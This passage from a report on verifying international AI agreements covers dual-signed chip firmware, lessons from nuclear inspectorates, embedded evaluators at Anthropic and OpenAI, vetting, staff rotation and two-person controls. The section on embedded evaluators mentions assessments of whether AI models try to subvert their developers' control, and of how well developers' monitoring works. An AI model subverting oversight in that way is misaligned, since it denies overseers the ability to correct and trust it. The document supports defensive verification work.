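A government could make a similar demand for firmware that hides a forbidden training run. The doctored firmware would have a different fingerprint from the approved version, so an honest publisher of reference measurements would expose it. But if the signer and publisher worked for the same vendor, one order could cover both. The government could also limit the demand to chips in a single data centre, so other customers would notice nothing unusual.

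The verifier should not expect a public dispute like Apple's, because a government can attach a duty of secrecy to a national security order and a vendor may prefer to cooperate. The problem also applies to Chinese vendors, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work.

### Second signatures, public logs and reproducible builds

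The most direct remedy is to require a second signature from someone outside the vendor. Caliptra firmware must carry signatures from both the vendor and the device's owner. If the chip maker has provided fuses for a fingerprint of the owner's key and the fingerprint is stored in them, the chip will not start firmware that lacks either signature. A stolen vendor key or a court order to the vendor is then not enough to start new firmware.

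Without the fused fingerprint, the protection is weaker because the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware file itself. A vendor could therefore supply a file with a key it chose. The chip would still include that key in its attestation, and an attentive verifier would see that it was the wrong one, but only after the firmware had run.

In an AI agreement, the owner is usually the prover, which may be colluding with the vendor. The second signature therefore protects the verifier only if the verifier holds the key for it. Caliptra allows only two signers, so a regime that wanted the vendor, prover and verifier to approve each firmware version would need to change the design or split one of the keys among several parties.

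It also matters who can replace the second signer. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes another open design, in which the later stages of start-up need the owner's signature. Under the documentation from Open Se Cura, a related project, either the chip's creator or its current owner must endorse a new owner's keys. If the creator's endorsement is enough, a vendor might be able to install a new "owner" and regain control.

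A second signature, like any rule that two parties must act together, makes blocked checks more likely, and here the delay could hold up an urgent security repair. The second signature is also only a formality unless the countersigner understands the firmware. Caliptra makes that easier because its code is public, and outside experts have examined it. A 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group set out to check, among other things, whether anyone could silently drop a measurement.

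Public logs make it hard to sign firmware in secret. The operator of a transparency log records the fingerprint of every signed version and combines all the entries into a single hash. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that combined hash. Anyone who has it can confirm that a version is in the log by using a short chain of other hashes, about 20 for a log with a million entries. Observers must also compare the combined hashes they receive to check that the operator is showing everyone the same log. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose improperly issued website certificates.

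NVIDIA's public list of reference measurements would be a useful starting point, but NVIDIA can edit the list, so it does not prove that nothing is missing. In a case like Apple's, a proper log would have revealed that a special version existed, but not what it did, and would not have prevented the phone from running it. If chips ran only firmware with proof of a log entry, a vendor could no longer deploy a secret version, but harmful firmware in the log would still run until someone examined it and objected.

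With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An outside verifier can therefore compile the reviewed source and compare the result with the signed firmware to detect changes an employee made after the review. This comparison does not detect a backdoor that reviewers missed in the source, or one that a corrupted compiler inserts into both copies. The verifier also needs access to the source code, which a vendor might allow only inside a closed facility.

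Vendors can also limit how many chips a single key affects. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working without regular licences. A thief with the licensing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests, among other safeguards, separate keys for different batches of chips. Matrosov and Pagani note that more keys are harder to track and secure, but each theft affects fewer devices.

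| Remedy | Prevents or reveals misuse? | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Second signature from the verifier, with its key fused into the chip | Prevents the vendor from starting new firmware alone | A careless countersigner; faults in the hardware; false device keys |
| Second signature without a fused key | Reveals an unauthorised second signer | Whatever the firmware did before the verifier noticed |
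| Public log of signed firmware | Reveals secret versions | Harmful code that nobody examines |
| Reproducible build | Reveals changes made after the code review | Backdoors in the source code or compiler |
| Separate keys for each batch | Does neither, but limits the damage from a theft | Anyone who controls all the keys |

These remedies work best together. A verifier who rebuilds the firmware from source before countersigning it can stop an altered file instead of discovering it later. Remedies that only reveal misuse need someone to act, and revocation has often been slow. Matrosov and Pagani found that the industry's shared list of revoked start-up programs lacked entries that were in Microsoft's version, so manufacturers that used it remained exposed to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

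None of this protects against false device keys from the factory. Caliptra partly addresses that problem by letting a chip's new owner write a fresh random value into the fuses when the chip arrives. The chip uses this value to derive an additional key that the factory has never held. The owner registers the key and from then on accepts only attestations that trace back to it. The chip has room for only two such values. The owner has to make sure that the first registration comes from the real chip, because someone with a stolen factory secret could imitate it. For an AI agreement, the verifier's own staff would probably have to witness that registration in the data centre.

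## How do inspectors fail, and what have inspectorates done about it?

The staff who witness a chip's registration would probably have other duties in the same data centre. A small team that is already inside can install network taps, apply seals, copy records and decide whether a scratched enclosure is suspicious. Sending a separate team for each task would cost more and expose the prover's secrets to more foreigners. Nuclear inspectorates combine tasks for similar reasons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material, check the layout of facilities, carry out surveillance and follow up tips from national intelligence agencies.

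The record of nuclear inspection is good overall. Baker compared three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. Weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. These failures happened mainly because the older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, not because individual inspectors did anything wrong. But the record includes only discovered failures, and a successful bribe might never be detected.

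### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

The best-known dispute about inspectors' loyalty concerns the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries. These inspectors searched sites, questioned Iraqi scientists, tagged equipment and maintained a network of cameras.

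In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years without the commission's knowledge. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians who maintained the relay stations for the camera signals also hid antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications, a use the commission had not approved.

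UNSCOM's leaders did approve a different eavesdropping operation. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, described inspectors using radio scanners to learn how Iraq's security services were hiding weapons material. Ritter complained that the United States later took control of the operation and stopped sharing enough of the results. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that it had spied for the United States, and American officials said their help was meant to defeat Iraqi concealment. Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own ends, including to follow Saddam Hussein's movements.

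Much of Gellman's evidence came from unnamed officials, so outsiders cannot establish how far the covert operation went. But the suspicion harmed inspections before anyone had published evidence for it. Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, accusing them of spying, and let them back only after a diplomatic crisis. UNSCOM left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never readmitted it.

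The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Because they were UN staff, Article 100 of the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

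Critics feared that these rules would deprive UNMOVIC of the government weapons experts on whom UNSCOM had relied. UNMOVIC inspected 411 sites between late November 2002 and mid-March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, a result that later American searches confirmed. Its inspections ended too soon to show whether the critics were right, or whether a UN contract protects an inspector from a determined intelligence service.

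How much of this applies to AI depends on who would inspect. In a purely bilateral AI agreement, Chinese and American inspectors would openly work for their own governments, so nobody would expect them to be neutral. UNSCOM's problem would return if the parties created an international body. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one such hypothetical body, a secretariat run jointly by the United States and China that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access to suspicious sites. If both governments lent it staff, each would have reason to suspect the other's.

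An honest inspector can also be a security risk to the host. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections. An AI developer's trade secrets might be easier to carry away than the secrets of a missile, since an inspector could remember a training method.

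### When a state refuses an inspector

Under a standard IAEA safeguards agreement, the agency proposes each inspector to the state by name, with the person's nationality and qualifications. The state may object, or withdraw its consent later. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. A prover can therefore block a check by rejecting particular inspectors, without refusing access to the site.

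Iran has used this right several times. In January 2007 it barred 38 inspectors, and the IAEA said it still had enough others for the country. The next large refusal, which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced on 16 September 2023, was more serious. Iran had withdrawn the designation of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group for the country, including experts in uranium enrichment. Grossi acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted this but said it seriously affected the agency's work. Iran blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany for using the agency's board for political purposes.

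The two cases differ in what the inspectors knew. An agency may have dozens of people with permission to enter a country but only a few who can tell from a change in pipework that a plant is preparing to enrich uranium further. The number of designated inspectors is therefore a poor measure of how many refusals the agency can withstand.

Iran rejected Grossi's request to reconsider. In November 2024, shortly before the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticising Iran, it said it would consider accepting four other experienced inspectors. Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law. The remaining inspectors left the country. Some returned in August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. When the board passed another critical resolution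 that November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. By then inspectors had visited undamaged facilities but not the bombed enrichment sites, and the agency could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

The 2023 refusals are a better guide to human single points of failure than the 2025 exclusion, which would have stopped any inspector, however experienced. After the refusals, inspections continued and looked normal to outsiders, but the team had lost some of its most expert inspectors. Nobody has shown that this caused the agency to miss a violation. An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable in the same way, because few people can recognise a subtly altered AI server, and a state could shrink that pool further by lawfully objecting to a few of them.

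### What trained inspectors miss

A loyal inspector who gets in may still overlook the evidence. Most published studies of seals test the seals rather than the people who examine them. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States studied how well seals reveal tampering. Johnston and Anthony Garcia reported in 1997 that the team had defeated all 94 types of seal it had examined, using quick, cheap and low-tech methods. The result doesn't measure how often inspectors make mistakes in the field, but it implies that an intact-looking seal is weak evidence that no one has tampered with it, unless the inspector knows what an attack on that type of seal looks like.

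In a Sandia National Laboratories experiment that Judi See published in 2015, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 precision-made parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. Nobody had tried to hide these manufacturing defects, so inspectors might do worse at detecting deliberate tampering.

False alarms matter as much as misses. If inspectors with those error rates examined 1,000 sealed enclosures, including ten that someone had opened, they would on average catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly suspect about 350 others. Fewer than 3% of their suspicions would be correct. Seal inspectors may well raise fewer false alarms than See's inspectors did, but a verifier under pressure to avoid embarrassing accusations could dismiss correct suspicions too.

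Rare violations are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. If most provers comply, treaty inspectors will spend years looking at intact seals, so they will face the conditions in which people miss the most targets.

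These errors are more likely to ruin an inspection if the whole team shares them than if they are random. Suppose the prover has opened 20 of a site's 1,000 enclosures. A team that examines 100 at random and makes no mistakes has about an 88% chance of finding at least one opened enclosure. If the team independently misses each opened enclosure it examines 15% of the time, the chance falls only to about 83%. But if nobody on the team can recognise the prover's method of replacing seals, the chance is zero, just as it would be if the prover had bribed the whole team. An inspectorate can look for such gaps by secretly placing tampered seals among the genuine ones and seeing whether its staff report them.

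### Escorts, mixed teams and outside laboratories

Escorts are the oldest safeguard, and they mainly protect the host. A state may send its representatives along with IAEA inspectors as long as they do not delay or impede the work. An escort can see an inspector enter the wrong room or photograph something outside the agreement. Escorts don't help the verifier when the host has bribed an inspector, because they work for the host.

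Teams of mixed nationality partly address that problem. No single government can direct every member, so an inspector who means to ignore a broken seal has to worry that a colleague from another country will notice. This works only if the colleague can see the same seal and understands it. If a team has one enclosure specialist and the other four members defer to that specialist, nobody independently checks the specialist's work on enclosures.

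Having different people collect the evidence and judge it goes further. IAEA inspectors have traditionally removed metal seals and sent them to headquarters in Vienna, where other staff compare them with images made before use. The agency also wipes surfaces at nuclear sites for traces of uranium and plutonium and sends the samples under code numbers to laboratories in several countries, so that the analysts do not know where the samples came from. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples for off-site analysis to at least two designated laboratories. An AI inspectorate could do much the same with circuit boards or copies of firmware.

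Outside analysis cannot correct for a dishonest sample. An inspector who chooses which machines to test, or lets the prover choose them, can give several good laboratories the same misleading evidence. The verifier would do better to draw the sample at random after the team arrives, record who handles each item, and have a second person confirm serial numbers on site.

The remedy for refusals is a larger pool of inspectors and stricter rules about objections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state refuses in writing within 30 days, and once notified of an inspection, the state may not remove anyone from the team for it. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to list up to 300 inspectors each. A long list helps only if it contains enough specialists, so an AI agreement could set a minimum number of inspectors for each skill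 and let the verifier treat a shortfall as a refusal to be inspected.

Inspectorates also screen and rotate their staff, but these safeguards all depend on the inspectorate having a right to be on site. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. The Iranian case fits that view, since a better staffing plan would not have kept inspectors at the enrichment sites in 2025.

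### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies began to let outside evaluators work on their premises, under voluntary arrangements rather than a treaty. The evaluators study how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work, and no other state relies on them to confirm a limit on AI. They are still the closest existing parallel to inspectors working inside an AI developer, and they raise the same questions about access, loyalty and publication.

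On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, and it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes further terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer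 data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI plans two assessments with METR, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and would set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have agreed only preliminarily on the second, which would test OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

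Two of the other assessors have published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed access to models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
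| Company's control over reports | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and the effect on its conclusions |

Two of OpenAI's terms raise problems that also occur in treaty inspection. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which gives it a right of refusal like a state's under IAEA rules. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee is independent of management but belongs to the organisation under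 assessment, whereas the IAEA's board represents many governments.

Under the other term, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against mistakes and gossip, but in a treaty regime it would let the prover keep an employee's uncorroborated report of a violation out of the published findings.

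The four assessors are mostly checking different things. Apollo is examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's subject overlaps with METR's, so one might catch something the other missed. In much of the other work, an error by one team would go uncorrected unless OpenAI's staff noticed it.

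### One evaluator for two companies

METR's list of its evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In 2026, METR's staff worked deeper inside both companies, and others relied more on what they reported.

There are good reasons to use the same evaluator at more than one company. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and a team that has seen how one company monitors its models can ask better questions at the next. It could also apply a single standard to competitors. METR studied the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between them.

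In the same report, METR attributes this to its dependence on good relations with the companies, which affected how it designed the exercise. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of any of its information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final publication. But an evaluator with these incentives may soften its findings even if nobody bribes or threatens it. Having several clients could reduce this pressure, because losing one would hurt METR less than it would hurt an evaluator with only one. It could also increase the pressure, because a harsh report on Anthropic might make OpenAI more cautious about what it shows METR.

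METR's reports from November suggest that it will contradict a company that hosts it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But readers must take much of its reasoning on trust, and no second evaluator has published a check of that reasoning from the same evidence.

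METR accepts no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses significant amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects to METR's personal ties and lack of power rather than its funding. The post quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The comparison with accountants is a fair standard for a treaty inspectorate, but the ties do not show that METR has altered a finding. The argument about authority is stronger because it would hold even if no one at METR knew anyone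 at Anthropic.

Because the companies share an evaluator, a dangerous behaviour that METR's methods overlook at one may go unnoticed at the other. A successful intrusion at METR could also expose secrets from more than one company. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near-misses that year. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

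METR limits the damage a careless or disloyal evaluator could do to AI companies by restricting who sees what. According to METR (2026), only the researchers involved in evaluating a model can see its output, and staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames. These rules also protect the companies from each other, but they leave fewer colleagues able to notice when an evaluator makes a mistake or suppresses a result. A treaty inspectorate would face the same conflict between secrecy and checking, and would need at least two people with full access to each body of evidence.

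The choice between METR and another American evaluator would make little difference to a foreign government. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in the United States, so China would have to treat them as a single bloc in any agreement that the US government might want to break. Chinese inspectors, or inspectors from a third country with their own right of access, would have to examine the original evidence themselves.

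## Can vetting and rotation stop a disloyal insider?

An inspectorate will want to know whether it can trust people before it gives them full access to the evidence. Governments traditionally vet such staff with background checks, interviews and sometimes lie detector tests. Some governments also rotate staff so that nobody deals with the same counterpart for long.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

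Vetting is difficult mainly because disloyal employees are rare. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary agency that gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The Council considered this accuracy higher than the research supports. The agency decides how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

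| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The first setting flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The second misses eight of the ten spies. It still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

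When doctors screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, they usually have a more accurate test for patients who come up positive. The National Research Council found no such test for people who fail a polygraph. It concluded that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The US Energy Department later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

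An AI verification regime would have far fewer people in sensitive roles, and foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to recruit each of them. The share of disloyal staff might therefore be higher than one in 1,000. About 5% of those who failed at the first setting would be disloyal if the share were 1%, and about 36% if it were 10%. At either rate, the regime would still have to investigate or lose about one in six of its loyal specialists.

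Passing a polygraph test can also do harm if it makes managers less watchful. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The Council warned that trained spies might beat the test, and that overconfidence in it could lead agencies to relax other precautions. But it thought polygraphs probably deter some wrongdoing and prompt some confessions, because employees believe they work.

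### Warning signs and trusted colleagues

Background checks and reports from colleagues can fail too, even though they look at what people have actually done. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases in which they did, and advises organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that anyone will read warning signs correctly. It also reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This is a strong reason to guard against insiders, but it does not show how likely any one employee is to steal.

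Two American cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) show how organisations miss warning signs. In the first, Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. During his training, colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism and some had complained. His supervisors nevertheless wrote favourable evaluations, and the army, which was short of psychiatrists, promoted him. The FBI had meanwhile intercepted his emails to the extremist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. In the only outside check on Hasan, an investigator relied on his personnel file, which contained the supervisors' praise but not their worries, and closed the inquiry without interviewing him.

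An AI inspectorate could easily repeat this. A manager who has only three staff who understand sealed enclosures has a reason to explain away odd behaviour by one of them, and a security officer who reads only that manager's reports won't learn about it.

The other case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. A panel of outside experts found in 2011 that Ivins had a psychiatric history that should have barred him from a security clearance, but nobody had followed it up. Few others could analyse the powder, so Ivins was one of the experts who helped the FBI examine it, which gave the culprit access to evidence if the FBI's conclusion was right.

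Vetting helps even less against coercion. In December 2004, a gang took hostages at the homes of two Northern Bank employees and made the men help steal more than £26 million from the bank's Belfast vault. A perfect background check on both would not have prevented the robbery, because the gang could force even loyal employees to use their access.

### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US military screens people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons before they take the post, and monitors them for as long as they hold it. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s, a certifying official reviews each candidate's background investigation and medical records and interviews the candidate. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues are then supposed to report heavy drinking, debts, emotional trouble or a new prescription, and the official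 can suspend the person or withdraw the certification.

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, published figures for the programme in 1991. The military decertified about 5,100 of roughly 120,000 people in 1975, or 4.3%, and about 2,000 of roughly 66,000 in 1990, or 3%. These people had already passed the initial screening, so the figures are good evidence that one check at hiring is not enough. They are less useful for judging the risk from spies, because common grounds included drug and alcohol abuse, misconduct and illness, and nobody knows how many of those removed would have done harm. The rate may have fallen because staff became more reliable or because commanders became more lenient.

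Continuous observation also depends on colleagues being willing to report one another. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests. The scandal eventually involved dozens of officers, all working under the reliability programme. Some had not cheated but had known and kept quiet. Cheating on a test is far less serious than betraying a treaty, but the case shows how a close-knit team can come to treat a breach as normal.

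Decertification would create its own problems for an AI regime. If the regime had seven key custodians and a 3% chance of losing each one in a given year, it would have about a 19% chance of losing at least one that year. It would need trained substitutes so that a missing custodian didn't block a check. It would also have to watch the certifying officials, because an official who can clear an accomplice or remove an honest custodian has power over every layer those people serve.

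### Rotating officials in the laboratory

Rotation is meant to make corrupt deals harder to strike, and the German federal government uses it for that purpose. It is not a way to identify disloyal staff. It is hard to tell from real offices whether rotation works, because successful bribery is secret and governments often introduce reforms just after a scandal, when people are already being careful.

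Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation with a game, published in 2004. One player, acting as a firm, could offer money to another, acting as a public official. The official could accept or refuse, and then chose between a neutral decision and one that favoured the firm but harmed the other participants. Officials who took the money were still free to choose the neutral decision. In one version, the same two people played together in every round, so each could reward the other's good faith in the next. In the other, the experimenters matched firms and officials at random each round.

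In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink reports that random matching significantly reduced both bribes, by roughly half, and harmful decisions, by roughly two-thirds. This is probably because a firm has little reason to pay a stranger who can keep the money without returning the favor and whom it may never meet again. However, the fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of players could account for some of the gap.

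Later experiments support the main result but differ on who changes behaviour. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to reciprocate a bribe when they faced strangers, and German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. Špalek (2020) describes a version in which officials had committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes.

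A laboratory game can isolate the effect of a continuing relationship, which is difficult to do in an office, but it cannot reproduce the threat of prison or a payment large enough to change someone's life. The players were also anonymous, so a firm could not find its former official after the round ended, whereas an intelligence service can find an inspector who has been reassigned. Rotation would break up a friendship between an inspector and the manager of one data centre, but a state that owns or controls all the data centres can bribe an inspector once and benefit wherever that inspector goes next.

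### What rotation costs

Rotation lets more people into sensitive positions. Suppose 12 inspectors take turns visiting a site, one each month, and each has an independent 2% chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is about 22%, compared with 2% for a single permanent inspector. But a disloyal inspector in the rotation controls only one visit in twelve, and an honest colleague will probably arrive the following month.

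Whether rotating inspectors is worthwhile depends on how long the evidence of tampering lasts. An inspector who takes over a month later may still find a cable that bypasses a network tap, but won't find a broken seal that the prover has already replaced. Rotating firmware signers could make matters worse, because each new signer is another person who could approve a doctored file.

Rotation also reduces expertise. Suppose an inspector needs two years to learn to recognise an altered AI server. An inspector who stays for six years is fully competent for two-thirds of that time. If the inspectorate moves people on after three years, the share falls to one-third. The IAEA faces a similar problem, in addition to states refusing some inspectors, because it normally limits professional staff to about seven years, with exceptions.

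An inspectorate can keep much of the benefit of rotation without moving specialists out of their fields. It can draw at random, shortly before each visit, which specialist will go, so that the prover cannot be sure of meeting the inspector it has bribed. This requires several people with the same skill and won't work in a field with only one qualified person.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A current criminal case illustrates how an employee might get into a restricted room without holding a sensitive post. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors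 allege that the engineer installed it around 28 September, two days before the discovery, and was not authorized to enter the room.

The conference room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added one and that, according to the FBI, it filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

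The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). In late November a judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, pointing to his contacts with Saudi officials. The hearing was set for 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

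These accounts don't describe how OpenAI had vetted the engineer, so the case can't show that vetting failed. If the allegation is true, the weakness was that an employee could enter a room where he had no work to do, and OpenAI dealt with it by finding the device and installing a camera. A verifier would need the same measures for the rooms where its analysts work, even if it trusts their background checks.

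### Vetting when power is divided

Suppose each person in a sensitive role has a 2% chance of being disloyal, and vetting halves that to 1%, which probably overstates how well vetting works. The table gives the chance of a false pass if people fail independently.

| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| One person can defeat the check | 2% | 1% |
| Two people would have to collude | 0.04% | 0.01% |

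Dividing the power between two people without vetting either leaves 1/25 of the risk that remains after the best vetting alone. Vetting is still worthwhile once the power is divided, because halving each person's risk cuts the risk that both are disloyal to a quarter. It can also uncover links between colleagues, such as a shared former employer or a family tie, that would make the independence assumption false. The lower row does not apply if one government vets both people and can give them orders.

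When one person's decision is final, a foreign intelligence service can wait until that person is going through a divorce or in debt, or it can threaten a relative. If the custodian refuses, the service can try again with the next custodian. Vetting makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but a verifier that can afford only one improvement should usually train a second qualified person rather than investigate the first more deeply.

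## Do two people check better and resist bribery better than one?

A second qualified person can perform a sensitive act jointly with the first, approve it, or check it afterwards. People use "two-person rule" for more than one of these arrangements, although the second person sees different things in each.

### Joint action, second approval and independent checks

In joint action, two people stay together throughout the work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires at least two authorised people to keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A guard who watches an engineer load firmware but can't tell one file from another does not meet this definition.

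With a second approval, one person requests an act and another authorises it. An engineer might submit a firmware file, which the HSM would sign only after a manager approved it. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces a US government security control, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder and weighing the danger of delay in an emergency. It also calls dual authorisation "two-person control", but an approver may see only a request on a screen, which is much less than a partner in joint action sees.

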